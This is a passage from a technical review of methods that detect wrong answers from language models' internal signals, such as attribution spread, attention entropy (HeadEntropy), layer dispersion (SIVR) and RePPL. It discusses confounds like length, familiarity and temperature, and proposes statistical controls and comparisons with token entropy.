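A difference in shares with no difference in the raw scores suggests that normalisation caused the difference in spread. Counting units with an absolute score above 0.04 gives 101 for both answers. A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, since doubling every score pushes more units over it. It therefore makes sense to report both raw and normalised results and to compare answers with similar logits.

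It isn't clear how large this effect is in practice. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared correct answers from Llama 3 8B with wrong answers that depended little on the person or thing in the question. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the subject's name were about 5% shorter for those wrong answers. Reducing the main unit's score by 5%, from 8 to 7.6, would lower its share only from 62% to 60%, and reducing every score by 5% would leave all the shares unchanged. But the difference could be larger at the position where the model produces its answer, which these measurements don't cover.

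### Length and position

Length matters most when the units are tokens or passages. *DioR* (2025), a method for deciding when a model should retrieve documents, treats evenly spread attribution as a sign of hallucination. The maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten tokens and 3.69 for forty, so a fixed cut-off of 2.5 could never flag a ten-token text, even one with perfectly uniform scores.

Dividing the spread by its maximum corrects for the upper limit but not for the tail of low scores. Wei and colleagues found that, in reasoning text, a passage's importance to later passages fell steeply over the first few steps and then levelled off at a low value. Each extra passage therefore tends to add another small score.

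Answer length has already confounded related warning signals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across sampled answers. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral 7B. The average length of the sampled answers, which can be measured without access to the model's internal states, detected errors with mean AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore.

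Faulty marking can make this worse. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that marking errors systematically bias AUROC when they are correlated with the uncertainty score. In their experiments, answer length did well as a detector when software marked answers by word overlap, but came last when a language model did the marking.

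However, this problem doesn't always occur. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty measures did not vary consistently with length.

One check is to compare the groups within narrow bands of length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector and reported AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the length distribution. The top quarter ran from 174 to 854 characters, a range wide enough that length could still affect the result within it. In the longest tenth, the AUROC was 0.865, based on only 31 examples. For questions about years, it is easier to avoid the problem by asking for only the year and choosing names with equal numbers of tokens.

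The position of the scored token is a subtler problem. It makes sense to score an uncertain question at the first point where its sampled answers differ, but a confident question may have no such point. If the researcher then scores confident answers at the end of the question and many uncertain ones after "179", the two groups differ in position as well as uncertainty. Pairing the questions and scoring each confident answer at the same token index as its uncertain partner removes the difference in position.

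### Familiarity and question type

Familiarity is probably the hardest confound to remove, because models tend to be consistent about famous people and inconsistent about obscure ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, suggests how strongly familiarity can affect a model's internal state. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about 504 athletes, writers, musicians and cities. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

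Brzezinka squared the activations of a layer's feed-forward neurons at the end of the prompt, converted them to shares, and computed the shares' entropy and sum of squares. Both measure how widely activity is spread, not importance. The better measure, at its best layer, separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The answers also differed in uncertainty. In the largest model, semantic entropy averaged 0.26 for famous athletes and 1.29 for obscure ones, so sorting these questions by uncertainty would largely sort them by fame.

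Among famous athletes, the same measures were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.68, about the same as the 0.70 from the entropy of the first answer token, and the wrong-answer group had only nine athletes. Brzezinka concludes that dispersion detects familiarity rather than reliability. That seems right if reliability means correctness, but correctness isn't the same as uncertainty, and the study didn't test whether dispersion tracks uncertainty among equally famous people. The AUROCs also don't show the direction of the difference, because Brzezinka replaced any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. The paper interprets wide activity as the sign of an unfamiliar name, but a layer with the reverse pattern would have received the same score.

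If familiarity is responsible, spread should change with popularity even among questions that the model answers equally consistently. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) suggests checking whether internal signals change steadily with the logarithm of popularity. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) averaged normalised page length, page views and external links. Either measure could be used to match confident and uncertain questions on popularity.

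Good matches may be scarce at the extremes of popularity. In Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B was right about only 5% of the least popular subjects, compared with 52% of the most popular. Page views only roughly reflect how often a name appeared in training. It also helps to compare two facts about the same person, one that the model gives consistently and one that it doesn't, although the two questions will then differ in type.

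Question type can itself create differences. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), attention entropy in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B identified hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.94 when the prompt included a passage of evidence, but the effect did not carry over to datasets without one. Even small differences in wording matter. Brzezinka's questions about cities began with "What is" and the others with "Who is", and a probe trained on cities in the largest model scored only 0.65 on musicians. When all the questions used one neutral wording, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, though in the largest model the probe trained on cities still scored only 0.82 on writers.

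If researchers measure deviations from a reference state averaged mostly over famous people, obscure people may deviate in more coordinates for that reason alone. The average should include both groups equally.

### Temperature and the choice of answer

Temperature $T$ changes how a model samples from its logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature can move a question from the confident group to the uncertain one without changing the spread of its importance scores. If the only candidate answers are two years with logits 2 apart, the leading year has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 79% at 1.5. The logits and the hidden state at the end of the question stay the same, and so do the importance scores for either year at that position.

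Researchers should use one temperature for every question and then repeat the labelling at another. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature to check the correlation between uncertainty and probe accuracy, not the number of important features. Other sampling settings matter too. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the smallest set of tokens that covered 95% of the probability. Under this rule, if one token has 96% of the probability, the model always chooses it.

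Scoring a sampled answer instead of the most likely one biases the comparison further. Sampling nearly always returns the top answer when the model is confident, but often returns a less likely answer with a lower logit when it is uncertain, so the two groups again differ in output size. Scoring the greedy answer for every question avoids this. Another useful check is to score the second most likely answer to each question the model is confident about. If importance is as spread out for these answers as for the uncertain ones, spread may reflect how weakly the model supports a particular answer, not how uncertain it is about the question.

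### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Choosing the best of many layers can produce a seemingly good result even when the labels are random. Brzezinka shuffled the famous and invented labels 10,000 times and picked the best layer and measure each time. With 84 athletes, the highest AUROC averaged around 0.65, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded roughly 0.70 to 0.715, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.68 from the best layer could therefore easily arise by chance, even though the nominal chance level is 0.5.

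The study's main result passed this test. It also held when Brzezinka chose the layer and measure using half the athletes and tested that choice on the other half, with average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97. Researchers can also adjust how they limit extreme activations, which Brzezinka clipped at the 99th percentile. In the smallest model, clipping at the 95th percentile instead lowered the AUROC for entropy at the reported layer from about 0.94 to 0.51, though a strong signal remained at a different layer, with an AUROC of 0.91.

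### A control protocol

The following steps deal with most of these problems:

1. **Fix the choices.** Use one dataset to choose the layers, scoring method, reference state and spread measure. Write them down before running the main test.
2. **Match pairs of questions.** Pair each uncertain question with a confident one that has the same wording, a name with the same number of tokens and similar popularity. Both greedy answers should be right, or both wrong. Calculate the difference in the logarithm of the effective number for each pair, then average the differences.
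3. **Shuffle the labels.** Swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeat the analysis thousands of times, including any selection of layers. The real difference should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled ones.
4. **Try random units.** In a test that keeps only the highest-scoring units, also keep equal numbers of random units. If uncertain answers need more random units too, they may simply be more sensitive to damage.
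5. **Fit a regression.** Use it to adjust for differences that remain after matching, as described below.
6. **Resample by question.** Draw whole questions, or whole pairs, with all their answers. Treating twenty identical answers to a question as independent would make the standard error about 4.5 times too small.
7. **Repeat on a held-out model and dataset.** Run the finished analysis once on each. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), hallucinated responses had more diffuse attention in most heads of the LLaMA and Mistral models, the reverse of the paper's main pattern, though the difference was less statistically significant there.

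A suitable regression is

$$\ln N_{\text{eff}} = b_0 + b_1U + b_2H + b_3\ln L + b_4z + b_5F + e$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of units, $U$ is the entropy of the sampled answers, $H$ is the token entropy at the scored position, $L$ is the number of tokens in the question, $z$ is the logit, $F$ is the logarithm of page views, and $e$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $b_1$ shows whether spread still rises with response uncertainty when the other quantities stay fixed.

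Including token entropy makes this a demanding test because token entropy measures much the same thing as $U$. Gabriel and Wang found correlations of 0.54 to 0.76 between confidence in the first answer token and agreement among sampled answers. If token entropy and $U$ were the only predictors, a correlation of 0.76 between them would make the standard error of $b_1$ about 1.5 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Researchers should therefore fit the regression both with and without token entropy.

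A hypothetical example shows how much the result can change. Suppose 100 confident and 100 uncertain questions fall into two bands by the probability of the scored token. The averages are geometric means, to match the logarithms used above.

| Token probability | Confident questions | Average effective number | Uncertain questions | Average effective number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 110 | 1.10 |
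| 0.8 or below | 20 | 200 | 80 | 220 | 1.10 |
| All | 100 | 115 | 100 | 192 | 1.67 |

Overall, the effective number is 67% higher for uncertain questions, but within each band it is only 10% higher. Most of the gap arises because uncertain questions usually have less probable tokens, and the remaining 10% might shrink with narrower bands.

The original association could still be real. Token probability is itself a sign of uncertainty, so spread could easily be linked to uncertainty through it. The smaller difference would mean that spread adds little information beyond token probability, which the model already provides.

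### What a causal test would need

None of these controls can show that wide spread makes a model uncertain. To test that, researchers would have to change the spread while keeping the content of the answer fixed, and check whether the model's uncertainty also changed.

Hidden-state coordinates are unsuitable for this test because a rotation can change how importance is spread across them without changing any output probability. The test would need neurons or other units that a rotation doesn't redefine.

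Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the logit of "1799" and 2.5 to that of "1796", its only rival. The probability of "1799" is then 99.9%. If five neurons each add 2 to "1799" instead, the probability stays at 99.9% when each also adds 0.5 to "1796", but drops to 73% when each adds 1.8. The spread for "1799" is the same in both five-neuron cases, so the difference in uncertainty comes entirely from what the neurons add to "1796".

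The experiment would work better if it fixed only the logit of the original answer, since fixing every logit would also fix the probabilities. Researchers could replace a leading neuron's contribution to that logit with an equal contribution from one randomly chosen neuron in some runs and from many in others, keeping the overall change to the hidden state the same size. If the many-neuron replacements consistently raised uncertainty more, that would be evidence that spread matters.

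The outcome measure should be the entropy of the answers. Cheang and colleagues measured the effects of their interventions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which captures how far the output probabilities move but not whether they become more even. Changing two probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90% produces a large divergence but no change in entropy.

The reverse experiment is more practical. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller and Chiaburu, 2026) proposes raising a model's epistemic uncertainty in a controlled way and checking whether attributions of that uncertainty change in response. Schiller and Chiaburu applied this framework to tables and images. To apply it to a language model, researchers could train the model on invented people who each appear in 100 passages. The year of death would be stated in all 100 passages for some people, chosen at random, and in only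 five for others. Random assignment would balance name length and wording on average, and every name would be equally common in training. If importance scores were more diffuse for the rarely stated years at the same logit, the frequency of the name in training couldn't explain the difference.

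## Testing whether spread predicts wrong answers

Even if wrong answers have more diffuse importance scores on average, the difference may be too small to serve as a warning. Suppose the logarithm of the effective number of units averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher for 5,000 wrong answers than for 5,000 right ones. With groups this large, chance would almost never produce such a gap. But if both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC is only 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUROC of 0.76 requires a gap of one standard deviation, and 0.85 requires about one and a half.

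A fair test therefore scores individual answers and compares spread with cheaper signals:

1. Generate one answer to each question by greedy decoding, mark it right or wrong, and compute the spread of its importance scores.
2. Compute the AUROC with the direction fixed in advance. If diffuse scores are supposed to mean trouble, an AUROC of 0.3 is a failure, not a 0.7 in disguise.
3. Compute the AUROC of token entropy on the same answers. Token entropy comes almost free with the answer, so spread has to beat it or add something to it. The same goes for answer length.
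4. Train a hidden-state probe to predict correctness, and test it on new questions from the same dataset.
5. Repeat the comparison on a different dataset without retraining the probe or changing any settings.

### Methods that use importance scores

Researchers have based confidence on importance scores since at least 2019, when Jha and colleagues proposed a measure called attribution-based confidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included it among confidence measures for machine learning in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems.

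Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more recent method for language models, RePPL, on question answering. RePPL samples ten answers to a question and scores the input tokens separately for each answer. The scores are attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, which takes much less compute than AttnLRP but gives a cruder estimate of importance. Averaging again over the tokens of the answer leaves one score per input token for each sample.

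RePPL then measures how much each token's score varies between samples. If token $i$ has a mean score of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the attribution part of the method, with its default settings, is

$$\text{InnerPPL} = \frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{i=1}^{T_0}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)$$

where $T_0$ is the number of input tokens. A token with a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 0.10 to the sum, and one with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.41. The method adds a small constant to the result and multiplies it by a second quantity, which is high when the greedy answer's tokens have low probabilities.

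InnerPPL measures spread between answers. It is zero if attention is distributed evenly over the same forty tokens in every sample.

Across three models and four datasets, RePPL's AUROC averaged 0.813, compared with 0.795 for EigenScore, the next best method that needs no training. When Huang and colleagues merged the four datasets, RePPL's average rose to 0.833. They also tested RePPL's two parts separately on Qwen2.5 7B. The last column below shows perplexity, defined here as the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens.

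| Dataset | Attribution part | Output part | Both | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.777 | 0.800 | 0.768 |
| SQuAD | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.781 | 0.755 |

The attribution part clearly beats perplexity on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, but is slightly or somewhat worse on the other three datasets. It seems most useful when combined with the output probabilities.

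Some of that value must come from the sampled answers themselves, because InnerPPL is zero when all ten have the same wording. Counting the distinct answers would capture some of the same information, but Huang and colleagues don't use that count as a baseline. They do use semantic entropy, which averaged only 0.70 on this model, so the attribution part is at least better than semantic entropy at measuring disagreement.

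Two of the three trained probes did better than RePPL. On the merged data, a small neural network given the last token's hidden state had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92 on the three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for RePPL. A logistic regression was about as good as the neural network. The third probe, based only on the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, did worse than RePPL on every model. All three probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets, which RePPL doesn't need.

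### Attention spread: HeadEntropy

HeadEntropy, introduced by Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, is the best-tested measure of spread inside a language model. It measures the spread of attention weights rather than importance scores. The two can differ because a head can attend strongly to a token whose vector has no effect on the answer.

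The method starts from the idea that training leaves attention settled where the model has learned something. The derivative of each attention weight $p_i$ with respect to its own raw score is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and adding these up gives the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of all such derivatives:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2 = 1-e^{-H_2}$$

Here $H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, defined as $-\ln\sum_i p_i^2$. Its exponential is the participation ratio, which is the effective number of tokens attended to, so the trace is one minus the reciprocal of that number.

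| Attention weights | Participation ratio | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 100 equal weights | 100 | 0.99 |

A small change in the raw scores changes the second pattern much more than the first. The trace also levels off quickly, so it mostly separates heads that focus on one token from heads that don't.

To check the link with training, Ostmeier's team used five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which are copies of the model released from different stages of its training. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 trivia questions with the right answers. For each step from one checkpoint to the next, they ranked the questions by how much probability the right answer gained, then called the top tenth "learned" and the bottom tenth "unlearned". The trace for learned questions fell below that of the middle 80% at all four steps, by about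 0.0035 overall. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 2\times10^{-12}$), but it is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace for unlearned questions was similar to that of the middle group, so attention did not become more diffuse when the right answer became less probable.

Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also leaves out part of the mechanism. The trace describes how easily a head's attention would move, but how much it moves during training also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure.

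HeadEntropy scores an answer by averaging the trace over tokens and then over all heads, and treats a high score as a sign of error. It needs no training. The test covered every combination of five models and five datasets except one.

| Dataset | HeadEntropy | Token entropy | Stated confidence | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.659 |
| HotpotQA | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.616 |
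| MedMCQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| FEVER | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 0.685 |

The attention score is an earlier measure based on how strongly each token attends to itself. HeadEntropy beats token entropy on all five datasets, but its results are much less consistent across models.

| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy |
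|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

HeadEntropy's whole advantage comes from the Qwen models. On the other two, token entropy averages 0.71 and HeadEntropy averages 0.63. In Llama 3.1 8B, where Wang and colleagues compared the number of important features, the average spread of attention barely predicts wrong answers.

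Ostmeier and colleagues point out that Llama was the only model that didn't write out its reasoning before answering, but they leave open why it did poorly. Cut-off answers may be one reason. They limited generation to 768 tokens, and excluded truncated answers from the training data but not from the test data. An answer cut off mid-reasoning is nearly always wrong. It is also unusually long, which could change its attention pattern. The Qwen models averaged 370 to 520 tokens of reasoning on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, so some of their answers probably reached the limit. Llama's answers there averaged 11 tokens. Neither answer length nor truncation is among the baselines, so it isn't clear how much of the AUROC they explain.

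Llama's attention heads do carry information about errors. A logistic regression trained on all 1,024 heads had an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA. Since the plain average predicts errors so poorly, diffuse attention is probably a sign of errors in some heads and of correct answers in others. A rule that always treats diffuse attention as a sign of a doubtful answer would then fail, even though spread is informative.

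Across models, trained HeadEntropy averaged 0.867 on familiar datasets, about the same as a hidden-state probe at 0.868. It is unclear how the two compare on new datasets because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, untrained HeadEntropy, at 0.736, matches a hidden-state probe transferred from another dataset, at 0.739. In the appendix, that probe scores only 0.62, and HeadEntropy's own transferred probe scores 0.74. The main text also reports the same 0.2% difference for both comparisons, so the authors may have mixed up the two probes. If the appendix is right, HeadEntropy does much better than the hidden-state probe on new data.

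### Dispersion across layers: SIVR

Spread can also mean how much a token's hidden state changes across the network's layers. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a detector called SIVR, which treats a token's hidden states at every layer as a cloud of points and measures the cloud in two ways.

**Circular variance** measures differences in direction. It scales each hidden state $h^l$ to length 1, giving $\hat h^l$, and averages over the $L+1$ states:

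$$c = 1-\left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h^l\right\|$$

Two states that point the same way give 0, two at right angles give about 0.29, and two opposite ones give 1.

**Generalised variance** measures the volume of the cloud. It is the logarithm of the determinant of the states' covariance matrix, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the variances along the cloud's principal directions. If a cloud has variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, its generalised variance is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the second variance shrinks to 0.01, the generalised variance drops to −3.22, although the total variance falls only from 5 to 4.01. A very small variance in one direction can therefore make the measure low even when the states vary widely in others, which is why SIVR also uses circular variance.

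Neither number measures how many units contributed to the answer. SIVR adds token entropy and a compressed version of the hidden states, then passes the whole sequence of tokens to a small transformer trained on labelled answers to predict errors. It uses 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing.

The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models.

| Dataset | SIVR, 3B | Token entropy, 3B | SIVR, 8B | Token entropy, 8B |
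|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 0.786 |
| SciQ | 0.857 | 0.729 | 0.878 | 0.775 |
| MedMCQA | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| MGSM | 0.757 | 0.647 | 0.890 | 0.615 |
| MATH | 0.835 | 0.628 | 0.791 | 0.712 |
| MMLU | 0.509 | 0.480 | 0.641 | 0.491 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.683 | 0.606 |
| Average of these seven | 0.740 | 0.645 | 0.791 | 0.658 |

Srey and colleagues report higher averages for SIVR, 0.795 and 0.809, because they include five fact-checking datasets. SIVR beats token entropy in every row, but many of the test sets contain only about 200 answers. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

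The two variance measures account for much of the classifier's performance. Without token entropy or hidden states, they averaged 0.771 and 0.740 across all twelve datasets, compared with 0.676 and 0.670 for token entropy alone. This shows that dispersion helps predict wrong answers, but it doesn't show that more dispersion means a worse answer, because the classifier can learn any pattern in these measures, including that low dispersion goes with errors.

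Automatic marking may have inflated the results for TriviaQA and SciQ. The researchers marked these answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. Santilli and colleagues found that this kind of marking can make answer length look like a good detector of errors. In the 3B model, SIVR's AUROC was 0.994 for the longest third of TriviaQA answers, but 0.847 for the short ones and 0.832 for the medium ones.

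Even with these labels, SIVR would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the 8B model's wrong answers on TriviaQA, it would have to flag about 40% of the right ones, compared with 67% for token entropy. Srey and colleagues found that SIVR tends to miss errors confined to one decisive word in an otherwise fluent answer, and to flag correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms. These false alarms fit the earlier evidence that internal dispersion can reflect familiarity.

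### Familiar data and new data

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared 19 internal features under matched conditions, using simple linear probes on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The researchers judged answers with a language model instead of word overlap. On a sample of SciQ answers, the model judge agreed with a person 94% of the time, while ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, agreed only 55% of the time.

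The table shows average AUROCs. The first column covers five models, and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B. "Internal variance" is the two SIVR measures plus token entropy, averaged over the answer.

| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same kind of question | Different kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to prompt relative to answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
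| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

On familiar data, none of the more elaborate features beat the mean hidden state. On a different kind of question, hidden states lost most of their advantage, while the performance of internal variance barely changed. This fits the idea that hidden states contain a lot of detail about the task, which a probe can easily learn to rely on instead of signs of error.

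However, internal variance isn't reliably the best choice. On Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention features again lost much of their advantage on new tasks, but the ranking of individual features changed substantially.

A linear probe trained on a single measure of dispersion can learn little more than whether high or low values suggest a wrong answer. Srey and colleagues found that this direction could reverse between datasets, so that probes trained on different ones sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders. Generalised variance alone scored 0.529 on familiar data and 0.661 on different kinds of question, but the researchers warn against treating this as a real improvement, because the new data may have happened to suit the direction the probe had learned.

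The low figures for token entropy also come from learned directions that failed on new data, and token entropy does much better when the direction is fixed in advance. The same study used probes trained on 256 claims from short biographies to test whether individual claims Qwen3 8B made in longer texts were true.

| Signal | Similar biographies | Average of eight other sets of texts |
|---|---|---|
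| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Probe on attention to prompt relative to answer | 0.771 | 0.638 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.669 | 0.682 |

The signals' ranking on similar biographies reverses completely on other texts, which included descriptions of cities, films and inventions, so the worst signal becomes the best.

The original SIVR experiments lead to the same conclusion. On Ministral 8B, a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on others had an average AUROC of 0.494 with hidden states, 0.587 with the full set of SIVR features and 0.606 with internal variance. Token entropy, which is computed from the output probabilities alone, averaged 0.644 on the same seven datasets. Internal variance therefore transferred better than hidden states, but token entropy outperformed both.

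To be useful on new data, a measure of importance-score spread should therefore not need a trained classifier. Greater spread must also consistently predict either more wrong answers or fewer, and the evidence from attention and hidden states gives little reason to expect that consistency.

### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra computation | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none | None |
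| HeadEntropy | Under 1% of the model's run | None |
| Hidden-state probe | Almost none | Often 128 to 256 |
| SIVR | Slightly more than a probe | Works with 128, better with more |
| Spread of AttnLRP scores | One backward pass for each scored token | None |
| Semantic entropy or RePPL | Several more answers, often ten | None |

Sampling is by far the slowest option. On Llama 3.2 3B, Srey and colleagues needed 5.2 seconds per trivia question for semantic entropy, 0.26 for SIVR and 0.25 for a hidden-state probe. Processing the samples together saves a lot of time. With two graphics cards and a different model, Huang and colleagues ran RePPL in 0.74 seconds per trivia question and 2.6 seconds per question about a passage. These times were 13% and 27% longer than those of a simpler method that also used ten samples, so most of the time is spent generating the samples rather than comparing their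 attention.

The figure for HeadEntropy depends on the attention weights being available. Fast attention software usually avoids storing them, and Huang and colleagues had to use the standard implementation to get them for RePPL. In a system built for speed, the overhead could be well above 1%.

The compute needed for within-answer spread falls between these extremes. For an answer that depends on one token, such as a year, a single backward pass takes much less compute than ten samples, but it requires keeping the intermediate values from the forward pass in memory. For a long answer, researchers have to choose which tokens to score or run a backward pass for each one. Token entropy covers every token with almost no extra compute, so spread would need a clear advantage in predicting wrong answers to justify the additional computation.

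### The limit set by confident errors

Confident errors put a ceiling on the AUROC of any signal that tracks only uncertainty. Suppose a detector perfectly sorts answers into uncertain and confident but has no other information. If a share $c$ of the wrong answers are confident and a share $u$ of the right answers are uncertain, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{c+u}{2}$$

With 30% of wrong answers confident and 20% of right answers uncertain, the result is 0.75. Better measurement of uncertainty can't improve it.

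Simhi and colleagues found that models made 9% to 43% of one kind of error with high certainty. If all the right answers were also certain, a detector based on uncertainty could reach an AUROC of at most 0.955 when 9% of the errors are certain, and 0.785 when 43% are. Real models also give uncertain right answers, which lowers the limit further.

Sampling doesn't remove this limit. Srey and colleagues suggest that sampling-based methods may have performed unevenly in their tests because some errors appeared in every sample. RePPL has the same limit. In Huang and colleagues' opening example, it flagged an invented name that Llama 3.1 8B generated with high token probabilities, but they acknowledge that it mainly detects errors that come with uncertainty.

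A probe trained on correctness can overcome this limit if the hidden state contains signs of an error that don't appear in the output probabilities. It can also rely on cues such as the subject of the question, which may explain why its accuracy drops so much on new data.

Importance-score spread could also overcome the limit, but only if confident wrong answers have more diffuse scores than confident right ones. The opposite is at least as plausible, since a strong but misleading cue could concentrate the scores on a few units. The most useful test would therefore include only answers to which the model assigned a high probability, say above 0.9. Token entropy would do little to separate right from wrong answers in this group, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 for spread would mean that it adds information.

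### What importance-score spread would have to beat

None of the studies discussed so far reports an AUROC for detecting wrong answers from the spread of a language model's importance scores within a single answer. RePPL measures variation between answers, HeadEntropy measures attention weights, and SIVR measures changes across layers. Wang and colleagues did not try to detect individual errors.

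Spread would need to at least beat token entropy on Llama 3.1 8B, the obvious model to start with. Token entropy averaged 0.723 in the HeadEntropy experiments and 0.658 on the seven datasets in the SIVR table. The target is higher on multiple-choice questions, because option entropy reached 0.805 on MMLU, slightly above the three-feature predictor of Patel and colleagues. On familiar data with labelled answers, spread would also have to compete with hidden-state probes that often exceed 0.8.

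Spread could still be worth computing if it predicts wrong answers less well than token entropy but improves the prediction when the two are combined. To check this, researchers can fit one logistic regression with token entropy and answer length and a second that also includes spread, then compare their AUROCs on a new dataset. The test needs to be larger than most of those above. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect an improvement of a few hundredths.
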